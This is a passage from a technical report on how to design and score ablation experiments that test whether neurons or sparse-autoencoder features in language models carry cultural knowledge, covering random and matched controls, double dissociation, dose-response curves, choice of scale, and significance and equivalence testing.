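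The control ablation should also change the model's state by the same amount as the target ablation. It's better to look for control features whose removal produces a change of that size than to scale up the change from a weaker feature. Subtracting five times a feature's contribution pushes the state past the point where the feature is absent, which is steering rather than removal.

The control features should come from the same layers as the target features, because a change at layer 2 passes through many more layers than a change at layer 25. Zhao and colleagues drew their random neurons from all layers without setting a number for each layer, although the culture-sensitive neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B were mostly in the first layer and in layers 6 to 8. Two other studies, by Yamamoto and colleagues and by Namazifard and Galke, report only the number of neurons in their random controls. Control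 neurons should also match the target neurons by module type. A uniform draw from Gemma-3-12B would take about 35% of the neurons from the attention modules, whereas about 10% of the neurons selected by Yamamoto and colleagues' cut-offs come from those modules.

The strictest control uses features that are just as active on the same questions but unrelated to culture. For each UK feature, the experimenter finds one in the same layer with a similar mean activation on UK questions and a culture-specificity score near zero. The sport feature from the earlier example would qualify. Removing it may well lower the score on the sport question, since the answer depends on the topic. But the drop should be the same for the UK and Indonesia, whereas removing a UK feature should lower the UK score more.

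Features selected for other cultures make another good control, because the same procedure produced them. In LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, Zhao and colleagues removed neurons that they had selected for each culture with an entropy score similar to CAPE. Accuracy on that culture's questions fell by 4.4 points, compared with 0.5 when they removed random neurons. Removing neurons selected for other cultures also lowered it by an average of 4.4 points. The selected neurons therefore mattered more than random ones, but no more for their own culture than for others, which the random control alone could not have shown.

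### Why one random draw is not enough

Delisle and Tan's results suggest that about 1% of features may do far more damage than the rest when ablated. If so, about 10% of random ten-feature sets will contain at least one of these features.

Yamamoto and colleagues drew random neurons ten times for each model. On CulturalBench, the standard deviation across draws was 0.3 points in Gemma-3-12B and 7.1 in Gemma-3-27B. In the larger model, removing random neurons lowered the score by 3 points on average. That average and standard deviation would fit one draw that lowered the score by about 23 points and nine that lowered it by less than one. Disabling the culture neurons in the same model lowered the score by 11.6 points, but Yamamoto and colleagues do not count this as statistically significant. To pass their test, the drop must stand out against a single randomly chosen draw as well as against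 the average, and one very damaging draw in ten is enough to prevent that.

The experimenter needs to compare the damage from removing the target features with the whole distribution of results from random draws, and a simple way is to rank them. If removing the target features does more damage than all $N$ random draws, the p-value is $1/(N+1)$. The smallest possible p-value with ten draws is about 0.09. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 draws, and reaching 0.01 takes 99. Random draws require only computing time, and the experimenter can run them on a subset of the questions if the full test is too slow.

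### Amnesic probing

A further control, used in work on grammar, is to put the removed information back. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, an older language model, uses parts of speech to predict words. They trained a linear classifier to read the part of speech from the model's internal state, projected out the directions it used, and trained another classifier on what was left. They repeated this until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common class. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

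Their first control removed the same number of random directions. In the second, they gave the model the correct part of speech as an extra input and retrained its output layer. (They call this a control for selectivity, but they use the word differently than this report does.) If the removal deleted only the part of speech, supplying it again should restore the score, so a score that stays low means the removal must also have deleted something else.

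For a coarse set of 12 parts of speech, the results were as hoped. The intact model predicted 94.1% of words correctly. Accuracy fell to 61.9% after the targeted removal, but only to 89.7% after the random one. Restoring the part of speech raised accuracy to 97.3%, above the original score, because the added input and retraining improve even an intact model by 3 to 4 points.

The results for a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object, were much less clear. To erase the 41 roles, the procedure removed 738 of the state's 768 dimensions. Removing as many random directions lowered accuracy to 12.3%, which left hardly any room for the targeted removal to do worse. The targeted removal lowered it to 7.1%. Restoring the roles brought accuracy back only to 73.8%.

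Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, which runs from the average of all other states to the average of that class. LEACE uses similarly few directions and provably removes everything that a linear classifier could use. These are the word-prediction accuracies after each kind of removal, in percent:

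| Method | Grammatical role, targeted | Grammatical role, random | Fine part of speech, targeted | Fine part of speech, random | Coarse part of speech, targeted | Coarse part of speech, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, Elazar and colleagues | 7.1 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| INLP, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | 8.7 | 4.7 | 14.6 | 4.9 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 | 94.0 | 65.4 | 93.9 | 86.9 | 94.1 |
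| LEACE | 86.8 | 93.7 | 71.0 | 94.0 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

In a repeat of the INLP experiment, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties. With the gentler methods, targeted removal always did more damage. Erasing grammatical roles lowered performance by 87 points in the original experiment, but by only 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, so most of the original drop was general damage.

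To restore only the cultural information after removing the UK features, the experimenter could set each feature to its average over other UK questions. This average identifies the country but adds nothing specific to the question being tested. If the score recovers, the features mattered because they identified the UK. If it stays low, either the features carried something more specific, such as facts about British snacks, or the removal caused other damage. This method avoids retraining on cultural questions, which could teach the model new answers.

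Mean projection is also a useful reference because, with 16 countries, it removes most of what a linear classifier could use to identify the country by removing at most 16 directions. If mean projection lowers the cultural score by 10 points and removing ten SAE features lowers it by 25, removing the features probably damages more than the model's information about the country.

### Swapping values instead of deleting them

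An ablated model's wrong answers might come from many kinds of damage, but general damage is an unlikely explanation if the experimenter can predict which wrong answer the model will give. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the *RAVEL* benchmark on this idea. Its entities include 3,552 cities, with attributes such as country, continent and language.

For a test of the continent feature, the model reads "Paris is in the continent of", and the experimenter replaces the feature's value with its value on a sentence about Tokyo. If the feature encodes the continent, the model should answer "Asia". The same swap in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". The *cause score* is the share of prompts about the target attribute where the answer changes to that of the other city. The *isolation score* is the share of prompts about other attributes where the answer stays the same.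 The overall score is their average:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac12\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}).$$

A method that changed nothing would have a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, so it would get 50% overall. Features from an SAE for Llama-2-7B did slightly worse, scoring 48.6% on new entities and 46.8% on new prompts across the benchmark's five types of entity, which include verbs and occupations as well as cities. The best method, which learned its directions by training on both goals, scored 60.1% and 65.6%. Huang and colleagues trained their own SAE on a modest set of Wikipedia sentences, and its reconstruction error alone would lower the isolation score. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, includes a version of this benchmark that selects features better, by learning which values to copy from Tokyo to Paris.

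Two of Huang and colleagues' findings matter for culture. Swapping a larger part of the state generally raised the cause score but lowered the isolation score, so neither score means much alone. Even the best method could not fully separate a city's country from its language. *MIB* (2025), another benchmark, has a similar test for Gemma-2-2B. Swapping the whole state failed to isolate the country, but swapping a learned set of directions worked well in the middle layers.

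A counterfactual ablation of the sport question would replace the features' values with those from the Indonesian version, and the cause score would be how often the answer changes from soccer to silat. To test isolation, the model could answer questions about the UK's capital and some arithmetic under the same ablation. If it names Jakarta as the UK's capital, the features carry the identity of the country as a whole, and "cultural knowledge" would be too narrow a label.

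A successful swap doesn't prove necessity, because the added information about Indonesia might override another source that would have been enough to produce the right answer.

### Double dissociation

An ablation may lower accuracy more on cultural questions than on a comparison task only because the cultural questions are harder. Suppose the right option's score always leads by at least 2 on the comparison task, but by less than 1 on a quarter of the cultural questions that the model gets right. An ablation that lowers every lead by 1 would then reduce accuracy only on the cultural questions.

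A *double dissociation* guards against mistaking a difference in task difficulty for selective damage. In this pattern, which neuropsychologists looked for in pairs of patients, ablating feature set A harms task 1 and spares task 2, while ablating set B does the reverse. Difficulty can't explain both results. Suppose that performance on both tasks depends on a single quantity $r$, such as the general quality of the model's state, and improves as $r$ increases. If ablating A harms task 1 more than ablating B does, it must lower $r$ further. It must then harm task 2 at least as much as ablating B does, but in a double dissociation it harms task 2 less.

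The simplest pair of cultural tasks uses questions about two countries, matched in topic and format. Removing the UK features should harm answers to the UK questions but not the Indonesian ones, and removing the Indonesian features should do the opposite. Topic and format can't explain this difference, but it could still mean that the features are needed for recognising the country rather than for cultural knowledge. To distinguish these, the experimenter needs a second pair, such as questions about a country's customs and questions about its capital.

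Yamamoto and colleagues found something close to a double dissociation between everyday knowledge and norms in Gemma-3-12B, though they don't present it as one. One set of neurons ranked highly only when the researchers selected neurons using BLEnD, and another only when they used NormAd.

| Neurons disabled | BLEnD | NormAd |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 55.4% |
| 6,740 selected only with BLEnD | 51.4% | 51.1% |
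| 6,642 selected only with NormAd | 62.2% | 50.5% |

Ablating the NormAd neurons leaves BLEnD performance mostly intact, but ablating the BLEnD neurons lowers performance on both benchmarks. On NormAd, the two ablations' results differ by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance with about 1,300 stories. The dissociation therefore runs in only one direction, which fits Yamamoto and colleagues' view that the same neurons can support both knowledge and values.

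Neuropsychologists have argued for decades about how much a double dissociation proves. In *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003), John Dunn and Kim Kirsner questioned the usual inference that the pattern reveals two separate mental functions. Separate functions would produce it, but other causes might too. Claiming that one ability is entirely spared also relies on failing to find an effect, and few tasks depend on just one mental process. David Plaut had already shown in 1995 that damage to a small reading network could leave it worse at concrete words than abstract ones, or the reverse, although it had no separate module for each.

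In a reply published the same year, Max Coltheart and Martin Davies agreed that the inference isn't logically valid but pointed out that no theory follows logically from data. In their view, a double dissociation is evidence like any other, and it supports whichever theory explains it best. Alan Baddeley also defended the method as useful, though not magic.

The objections are weaker for a language model, where the experimenter can measure small effects on thousands of questions. A study can report an upper limit on the damage to a task instead of claiming that the task is spared. The argument from a single quantity also works if ablation harms both tasks, as long as A does more harm to one and B does more harm to the other. But Plaut's result still applies, so a double dissociation shows only that two sets of features contribute differently, not that the model has a separate part for culture.

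### Dose-response curves

In 1988, Dunn and Kirsner pointed out that the argument that a single quantity cannot explain a double dissociation assumes both tasks benefit from more of that quantity. If the quantity is instead the model's tendency to answer "yes", and most correct answers are "yes" in one task and "no" in the other, then an ablation that raises the tendency and one that lowers it would produce a double dissociation. They proposed looking for another pair of conditions across which performance on both tasks rises or falls together. No single quantity can produce both patterns if its effect on each task is always in the same direction.

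Experimenters can separate selective from general damage by varying the amount of damage, or dose. The dose can be the number of features removed or the fraction $\lambda$ of one feature's contribution removed, with $a' = a - \lambda z_i v_i$ for $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. They plot cultural accuracy against comparison accuracy for every dose of target and random features. General damage explains the results if all the points lie on one rising curve, but not if removing target features lowers cultural accuracy more than removing random features does at the same comparison accuracy.

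In one example from Yamamoto and colleagues, the intact Gemma-3-12B scored 79.7% on CommonsenseQA and 64.2% on BLEnD. Disabling the usual culture neurons lowered these scores to 75.1% and 37.9%, while disabling those selected without the filter for answer format lowered them to 70.1% and 39.7%. The first ablation lowered the BLEnD score more than the second did but lowered the CommonsenseQA score less, which is the pattern Dunn and Kirsner asked for. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the gap on BLEnD is only 1.8 points and many of its items are variants of the same question.

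A dose-response curve also shows where an ablation stops being selective. As Yamamoto and colleagues raised the share of MLP neurons they disabled, accuracy changed as follows:

| MLP neurons disabled | BLEnD | CommonsenseQA | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.2% | 79.7% | 75.4% |
| 1% | 37.9% | 75.1% | 72.8% |
| 2% | 36.4% | 72.0% | 68.7% |
| 3% | 35.3% | 69.2% | 65.2% |

Ablating the first 1% lowered scores by 26 points on BLEnD and 3 to 5 on the other tasks. Ablating the next 2% lowered them by fewer than 3 points on BLEnD and 6 to 8 on the others. Yamamoto and colleagues stopped at 1% for this reason, but BLEnD scores may also have had little room left to fall, since 35% may be close to the no-country score. Testing doses below 1% would show how the initial 26-point drop on BLEnD developed, which the current curve covers in a single step.

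### Whether the answers keep the required format

An ablated model may retain the knowledge a question tests but fail to answer in a form that the scoring program accepts. If $v$ is the share of valid answers and $p$ is the accuracy among them, the reported accuracy is $v\times p$. A fall from 70% to 49% could mean that every answer is still valid but fewer are correct, or that 30% of the answers are invalid and the rest are as accurate as before. Invalid answers probably caused the two scores of about 0% on Yamamoto and colleagues' four-option reading test.

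Reporting $v$ and $p$ separately takes no extra work. Another solution is to count the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, which makes every answer valid. But a damaged model may then choose the same letter every time. Shuffling the options and recording how often the model picks each letter would reveal this. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on QNLI fell from 64% to 49% after Yamamoto and colleagues disabled the culture neurons. Half of the correct answers on that task are 0 and half are 1, so a model that always gave the same answer would score about 50%.

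Zhao and colleagues asked the models to answer with the full text of the chosen option instead of its letter, and used a program to match imperfect answers to the options. They report that the ablated models mostly kept to the format. For open answers, a reader or a second model should also check for repetition, broken sentences and changes of language, because measuring perplexity on ordinary text may miss problems that arise only when the model generates text.

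### Whether the losses are where the country had helped

The no-country score gives a floor for the total, but two ablations can reach that floor in different ways. The experimenter can tell them apart by sorting the questions according to how the intact model answers them with and without the country.

The following split of 1,000 questions is invented but matches Llama's two-option scores on CultureLens, 75.6% with the country and 69.9% without it. In the third column, the ablation makes the model ignore the country, and in the fourth it causes general damage.

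| Intact model's answers | Questions | Correct if the country is lost | Correct after general damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right only with the country | 120 | 0 | 106 |
| Right with and without it | 636 | 636 | 560 |
| Right only without it | 63 | 63 | 10 |
| Wrong both times | 181 | 0 | 23 |
| Total correct | | 699 | 699 |

Both ablations lower accuracy to 69.9%. After the first, all the new errors are on questions where naming the country had helped, and the model correctly answers 63 questions that it previously got wrong. After the second, most of the new errors are on questions that the model could answer without being told the country.

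Real results will fall between these extremes. When the model needs to be told the country to answer a question correctly, it often favours the right answer by only a small margin, and slight general damage could reverse that. The experimenter should therefore compare questions on which the intact model, given the country, was equally confident, and run the matched random removal on the same groups.

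The ablated model's wrong answers also help separate selective from general damage. On all questions where naming the country changes the intact model's answer, the experimenter can count how often the ablated model gives the no-country answer, meaning the one the intact model gives when no country is named. The test works better with four options than with two, because with two, any change from the original answer produces the no-country answer. A model that has lost only the country information should give the no-country answer nearly every time, whereas a model with general damage will often choose one of the other two options.

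## Computing selectivity from the scores

After running the controls, the experimenter has scores for the intact model, the target ablation and the random ablations. Selectivity is a comparison between these scores, and it can be calculated in several ways that can give conflicting results.

The results of Yamamoto and colleagues are detailed enough to try them all. In each of six models, they disabled the neurons that their gradient method had selected, which made up between 0.65% and 0.82% of the neurons they searched. They then disabled equally many random neurons, ten times per model, and averaged the scores. These are the results for two of the models:

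| Neurons disabled | BLEnD | CulturalBench | NormAd | WorldValuesBench | CommonsenseQA | QNLI | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B: none | 64.22 | 78.08 | 58.54 | 64.08 | 79.71 | 75.37 | 78.04 |
| Gemma-3-12B: 8,087 culture | 37.93 | 62.00 | 52.02 | 58.46 | 75.10 | 72.77 | 78.65 |
| Gemma-3-12B: 8,087 random | 63.57 | 77.31 | 57.55 | 64.03 | 79.18 | 75.46 | 78.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: none | 60.18 | 70.54 | 47.71 | 64.05 | 76.74 | 64.43 | 73.93 |
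| Llama-3.1-8B: 4,268 culture | 32.19 | 36.94 | 37.65 | 51.68 | 51.97 | 48.64 | 69.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: 4,268 random | 57.75 | 67.25 | 43.88 | 61.55 | 72.84 | 55.78 | 70.49 |

### The difference of differences

Let $A$ be a score after the target ablation and $R$ the average score after random ablation, with subscript $T$ for the target task and $K$ for the comparison task. Selectivity in percentage points is

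$$S=(R_T-A_T)-(R_K-A_K).$$

Each bracket is the damage to one task beyond what random removal does. With BLEnD as the target and CommonsenseQA as the comparison, Gemma has

$$S=(63.57-37.93)-(79.18-75.10)=25.64-4.08=21.56,$$

and Llama has

$$S=(57.75-32.19)-(72.84-51.97)=25.56-20.87=4.69.$$

Yamamoto and colleagues report the scores but not this difference, so this calculation and the ones below that use their scores are not theirs.

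BLEnD scores fell by the same amount in Gemma and Llama, to within a tenth of a point, so BLEnD alone does not distinguish the two results. CommonsenseQA scores fell about a sixth as much as BLEnD scores in Gemma and four fifths as much in Llama. In the other four models $S$ is between 15.1 and 24.0, so Llama is the exception.

The result also depends on the comparison task. For Llama, $S$ is 4.7 with CommonsenseQA, 18.4 with QNLI and 24.4 with MRPC. Their average, 15.8, would hide the low CommonsenseQA value, which deserves the most weight because CommonsenseQA is the closest match to BLEnD. That value may be a little too low because some CommonsenseQA questions are themselves cultural.

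### Correcting for chance

A model that guesses gets 25% on BLEnD and 20% on CommonsenseQA, so a drop of 26 points from 64% is most of what the model had to lose. If $I$ is the intact score and $c$ the chance level, the share of above-chance performance that the ablation removes is

$$L=\frac{I-A}{I-c}.$$

For Gemma, this is 26.29/39.22 = 67% on BLEnD and 4.61/59.71 = 8% on CommonsenseQA. For Llama, it is 80% and 44%. Random removal accounts for little of this, at 1–2% in Gemma and 7% on both tasks in Llama.

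Yamamoto and colleagues also ran the ablation on BLEnD's short-answer questions, in each place's local language. Guesses are rarely correct on these questions, so the share lost is just the drop in score divided by the intact score.

| Model | $S$ in points, BLEnD against CommonsenseQA | Share lost, BLEnD multiple choice | Share lost, CommonsenseQA | Share lost, BLEnD short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
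| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6 | 67% | 8% | 16% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.1 | 59% | 3% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.0 | 74% | 11% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.7 | 80% | 44% | 53% |
| Phi-4 | 20.0 | 74% | 16% | 25% |
| Falcon3-10B | 15.1 | 68% | 13% | 17% |

Apart from Llama, the models lost 59–74% of their above-chance score on multiple choice but only 16–25% of their short-answer score on the same three topics. This may be because a question in Korean hints at the country even if the model can no longer use the country's name. The scoring may also matter, since a short answer passes if it contains any of the annotators' answers, which favors answers that are popular in many places, while the multiple-choice version includes other countries' answers as wrong options. Or some of the neurons may help with multiple choice itself. Whatever the reason, the 67% figure for Gemma does not mean that it lost two thirds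 of its cultural knowledge.

The chance level may also be the wrong floor. If Gemma scored 35% on BLEnD without the country's name (Yamamoto and colleagues don't report this score), the ablation would have removed 90% of what the name contributes to the score.

### Why the verdict depends on the scale

Statisticians often prefer the log-odds of the accuracy $p$, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, to points or shares, because equal steps in log-odds correspond to smaller steps in accuracy near 0% and 100% than near 50%.

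Suppose an ablation lowers the log-odds of a right answer by 1 on every question in two tasks. If the intact model's accuracy is 50% on one task and 95% on the other, it falls to 27% and 87%, drops of 23 and 7.5 points. $S$ is then about 16 points, even though the log-odds fell equally on both tasks. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a work on the statistics of social networks, calls this kind of difference "mechanical" because it comes only from the curve that converts log-odds to probabilities.

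Plain log-odds still ignore guessing. If a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is $p=k+(1-k)c$, which gives

$$k=\frac{p-c}{1-c}.$$

The experimenter can take the log-odds of $k$ instead of $p$. The next table gives selectivity on all four scales. In each case, selectivity is the damage to the target task beyond that caused by random removal, minus the same quantity for CommonsenseQA. For the second column of figures, the damage to each task is first divided by the intact model's above-chance score on that task.

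| Model and target task | Points | Share of above-chance score | Log-odds of $p$ | Log-odds of $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, BLEnD | 21.6 | 58.5% | 0.82 | 1.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BLEnD | 4.7 | 35.9% | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NormAd | −14.6 | 6.5% | −0.65 | −0.07 |

On BLEnD, Llama's selectivity is about a fifth of Gemma's in points or plain log-odds, but around two thirds of it on a scale that allows for chance. On NormAd, the choice of scale changes even the sign of the selectivity. CommonsenseQA lost 20.9 points, much more than NormAd, but the intact model was only 14.4 points above chance on NormAd, so its score there could hardly have fallen as far. As a share of the margin above chance, the loss was slightly larger on NormAd.

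Statisticians call a difference of differences an interaction, and have long known that it can depend on the scale of the outcome. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a textbook, simulates an outcome that depends on two variables and finds a significant interaction, which disappears when the analysis uses the outcome's logarithm. In medicine, *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales* (2015) compares differences, ratios and odds ratios of risks, and argues that an effect is least likely to look the same in two groups when it is measured as a difference. If the same holds for ablations, selectivity is most likely to appear when score changes are measured in raw points.

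Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if some change of scale makes it vanish. In one of their examples, a Swedish study of lung cancer, smoking alone multiplied the risk by 21.7, asbestos alone by 10.2, and both together by 43.1. If the effects multiplied, the joint figure would be about 221, and if they added up, it would be 30.9. So the two exposures interact negatively on the multiplicative scale and, within the margin of error, not at all on the additive scale, and we can't tell from the data which scale is right.

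When ablation lowers the score on one task and raises it on another, no change of scale can remove the interaction, because rescaling doesn't change the direction of either effect. For example, disabling the culture neurons in Qwen3-14B lowered its BLEnD score by 30 points and raised its QNLI score from 71.3% to 76.2%, although QNLI is a poor match for BLEnD in other ways. Matched tasks also allow a comparison that doesn't depend on the scale. If both tasks have the same number of options and the intact model scores the same on both, the task with the lower score after ablation has lost more on every scale the two tasks share.

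Without such a match, the experimenter should choose the scale before seeing the results and report whether the other scales lead to the same conclusion. Berrington de González and Cox warn against choosing a scale only because it makes the interaction vanish, if nobody can interpret the result. The share of above-chance performance is probably the easiest to interpret, but it is unstable when the intact model scores close to chance. On NormAd, an error of one point in Llama's score after the ablation changes the share by seven percentage points.

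### How much the questions contribute to uncertainty

A different set of benchmark questions would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error of an accuracy $\bar s$ on $n$ independent questions is $\sqrt{\bar s(1-\bar s)/n}$, which is 0.47 percentage points for the intact Gemma on the 10,331 BLEnD test items.

The items aren't independent, however. Up to five of them are the same question with different wrong options. If a model always got all five right or all five wrong, the standard error would be 1.05 points. The same question about several countries adds further dependence. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, corrects for this with clustered standard errors, which treat each group of related questions as a unit. For each group $g$, let $D_g$ be the sum of its questions' deviations from the average score $\bar s$. With many questions, the clustered standard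 error is approximately

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}\approx\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g} D_g^2}.$$

If the scores in a group tend to be high or low together, their deviations add up and the standard error grows. On one reading benchmark with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. A bootstrap can make the same correction if it resamples whole groups, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrases. On BLEnD, the safest group is the original question with all its countries and options. On the other benchmarks, it is the question with all four instructions that Yamamoto and colleagues used.

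Testing both versions of the model on the same questions helps, because only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. Let $b$ be the number of answers that the ablation turns from right to wrong, $c$ the number that it turns from wrong to right, and $n$ the total number of questions. The drop in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, test such drops with an exact version of McNemar's test. If the ablation did no net harm, each changed answer would be equally likely to go either way, so the test computes the probability of getting at least $b$ heads in $b+c$ tosses of a fair coin.

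For example, Gemma's 4.6-point drop on CommonsenseQA is a net loss of about 56 of the 1,221 validation questions. Suppose that 90 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, 90 or more of the 124 would go from right to wrong less than once in a million tries. The paired standard error of the drop is 0.9 points, whereas treating the two scores as independent would give 1.7.

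Some answers flip between right and wrong even when the model is unchanged. When Kübler and colleagues reran the same Llama-3.1-8B on other hardware or with other software, rounding errors flipped 1.3–2.8% of its answers. An experimenter can estimate this baseline rate by running the intact model twice.

The target and comparison tasks have different questions, so the errors of their two drops are independent and combine as

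$$\text{SE}(S)=\sqrt{\text{SE}_T^2+\text{SE}_K^2}.$$

If the standard error on each task were about one point, the standard error of $S$ would be about 1.4 points. Llama's $S$ of 4.7 would then be small but distinguishable from zero.

### How much the random draws contribute

The result also depends on which random neurons were drawn. Across the ten draws in Llama, the standard deviation was 0.97 points on BLEnD and 1.24 on CommonsenseQA. If the two scores varied independently, their difference would have a standard deviation of about 1.6, so an $S$ of 4.7 is about three standard deviations from the result for a typical random set. Computing $S$ separately for each draw would be better, because a draw that damages one task often damages the other, and the shared damage would cancel.

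In Gemma-3-27B the draws varied far more, with standard deviations of 6.7 points on CommonsenseQA, 7.0 on WorldValuesBench and 9.9 on QNLI. Yamamoto and colleagues use a bootstrap test to estimate how often removing random neurons would lower a score by at least as much as removing the culture neurons did, and they require this probability to be below 5%. In Gemma-3-27B, only the drops on BLEnD and NormAd meet this threshold. Even the drop of more than 11 points on CulturalBench does not.

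An experimenter who wants to include both sources of uncertainty in one analysis can use the mixed-effects model described in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), which compares several systems on the same questions. The intact model, the culture ablation and the ten random ablations would count as twelve systems. The analysis estimates an average score for each system and an adjustment for each group of related questions. The experimenter can then judge how unusual the culture ablation is by comparing its average with the spread of averages among the ten random ablations.

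Selectivity needs to be tested on $S$ itself, because counting significant drops is a poor substitute. Of the six models, the drop was significant for six on BLEnD, five on CulturalBench, five on NormAd and three on WorldValuesBench. It was also significant for five on CommonsenseQA, a general benchmark, so the count doesn't distinguish CommonsenseQA from CulturalBench or NormAd. The conference poster by Yamamoto and colleagues mentions "only negligible impacts" on general benchmarks, but it gives scores only for Gemma-3-12B, and the CommonsenseQA drop is significant for that model.

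### Searching over layers and cultures

In a well-known cautionary example from neuroscience, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people, and found "active" regions because they had tested thousands of locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem, and that even causal methods can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

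A search over the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 14 cultures involves 588 tests. At the 5% level, about 29 would come out significant even if no feature had any effect. The simplest correction divides 5% by 588, but then the ranking method from the previous section would need nearly 12,000 random draws. Comparing maxima takes much less computation. For each random set, the experimenter runs the whole search and records the largest drop at any layer for any culture. With 19 random sets, the result is significant at the 5% level if the largest drop in the real search exceeds all 19 maxima. Kübler and colleagues use a similar test to check whether the worst drop among several benchmarks exceeds chance.

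The many random runs can use a subset of the questions. On MMLU-Pro, Kübler and colleagues dropped the almost half of questions whose answers never changed when they added some randomness to the intact model. The remaining questions still included 86% of the answers that flipped when the model was compressed to 4 bits. Such a subset is fine for detecting damage, but its scores aren't comparable with scores on the full benchmark.

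An experimenter who wants to find many features rather than one best layer may accept a few false positives. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected features. It gives each feature a synthetic copy unrelated to the task and selects the features that clearly outperform their copies. At a rate of 10%, it selected 129 features, so at most about 13 should be spurious on average.

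### Showing that a comparison task was spared

When a drop on a comparison task is not significant, the ablation may not have harmed the task, or the test may have been too weak to detect the damage. A 16-point drop on QNLI was not significant in Llama, where the random draws varied by 6.05 points, but a 1.2-point drop on MRPC was significant in Qwen3-14B, where they varied by 0.42 points.

After the culture ablation, Llama's QNLI score is 7.1 points below the average for the random ablations. If the random draws follow a normal distribution, the difference between the culture ablation and a single random draw would fall between a 3-point gain and a 17-point loss 90% of the time. That range is compatible with both no selective damage and severe damage.

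To show that a task was spared, the experimenter needs an equivalence test. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) describes the standard one, TOST (two one-sided tests), for models compressed to save memory. The experimenter first declares a margin $m$, the largest change that would still count as negligible. One test must rule out a drop larger than $m$ and the other a gain larger than $m$, each at the 5% level. Both tests pass when the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies between $-m$ and $+m$.

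The number of questions needed depends on the share $p_d$ whose answer flips in either direction:

$$n=\left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2.$$

The two constants correspond to the 5% level and to an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when the true change is zero. If 10% of answers flip, a margin of 2 points requires 1,546 questions and a margin of 1 point requires 6,183. The test requires more questions if the true change isn't zero.

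With the invented flips from before, the 90% interval for Gemma's drop on CommonsenseQA runs from about 3.1 to 6.1 points. The task counts as spared if the margin is 10 points, but not if it is 5 or 2. Similarly, *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, used McNemar tests and found a difference between the languages for four models. The differences were at most 4.8 points, and all twelve models that scored above the floor passed the equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. These results are compatible because a real difference can still fall within the margin.

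So the experimenter has to justify the margin and fix it in advance. For selectivity, it makes sense to base the margin on how much the ablation is expected to lower the cultural task's score. If the expected drop is 26 points, the margin could be a tenth of that, or 2.6 points, and meeting it would support the claim that the comparison task lost less than a tenth as much. Gemma-3-12B might meet this margin on MRPC. Its score rose by 0.6 points on about 1,700 sentence pairs, and if the ablation changed 10% of its answers, the interval would run from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 1.9.

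A model's answers can change even when its score does not. Singh compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 combinations of model and task. Accuracy was identical in 145 of these, but in 128 of the 145 the two models got different questions right. An ablation that turns 10% of the comparison answers from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right has affected the comparison task without changing its accuracy, so the experimenter should report $b$ and $c$ as well as the difference.

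### Selectivity between countries

The same subtraction works between cultures. For each of eight countries, Yamamoto and colleagues also disabled the neurons they had selected for that country and ranked the 16 countries and regions in BLEnD by how much their scores fell, with rank 1 for the largest drop. In every case, the country whose neurons they had disabled had the mean rank closest to 1 across the six models. That mean rank was 1.00 for China and South Korea, between 1.17 and 2.00 for five others, and 3.50 for Iran.

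Disabling the neurons for Mexico lowered scores for Mexico most (mean rank 1.17) and for Spain next (3.83). Yamamoto and colleagues take Spain's rank as a sign that historically related cultures share neurons. But Indonesia was close behind at 4.00, and Spain also came second when they disabled the neurons for China. Spain's scores seem to fall easily whichever neurons they disable. Ethiopia never ranked better than 11.5, perhaps because its scores had less room to fall.

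To correct for this, compare each country's rank with its average rank when the disabled neurons belonged to neither that country nor the one in question:

| Neurons disabled | Country or region tested | Mean rank | Mean rank with other countries' neurons disabled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Spain | 3.8 | 6.1 | 2.3 |
| Mexico | Indonesia | 4.0 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Spain | Mexico | 4.3 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
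| South Korea | North Korea | 6.5 | 11.7 | 5.2 |
| Indonesia | West Java | 2.0 | 8.5 | 6.5 |

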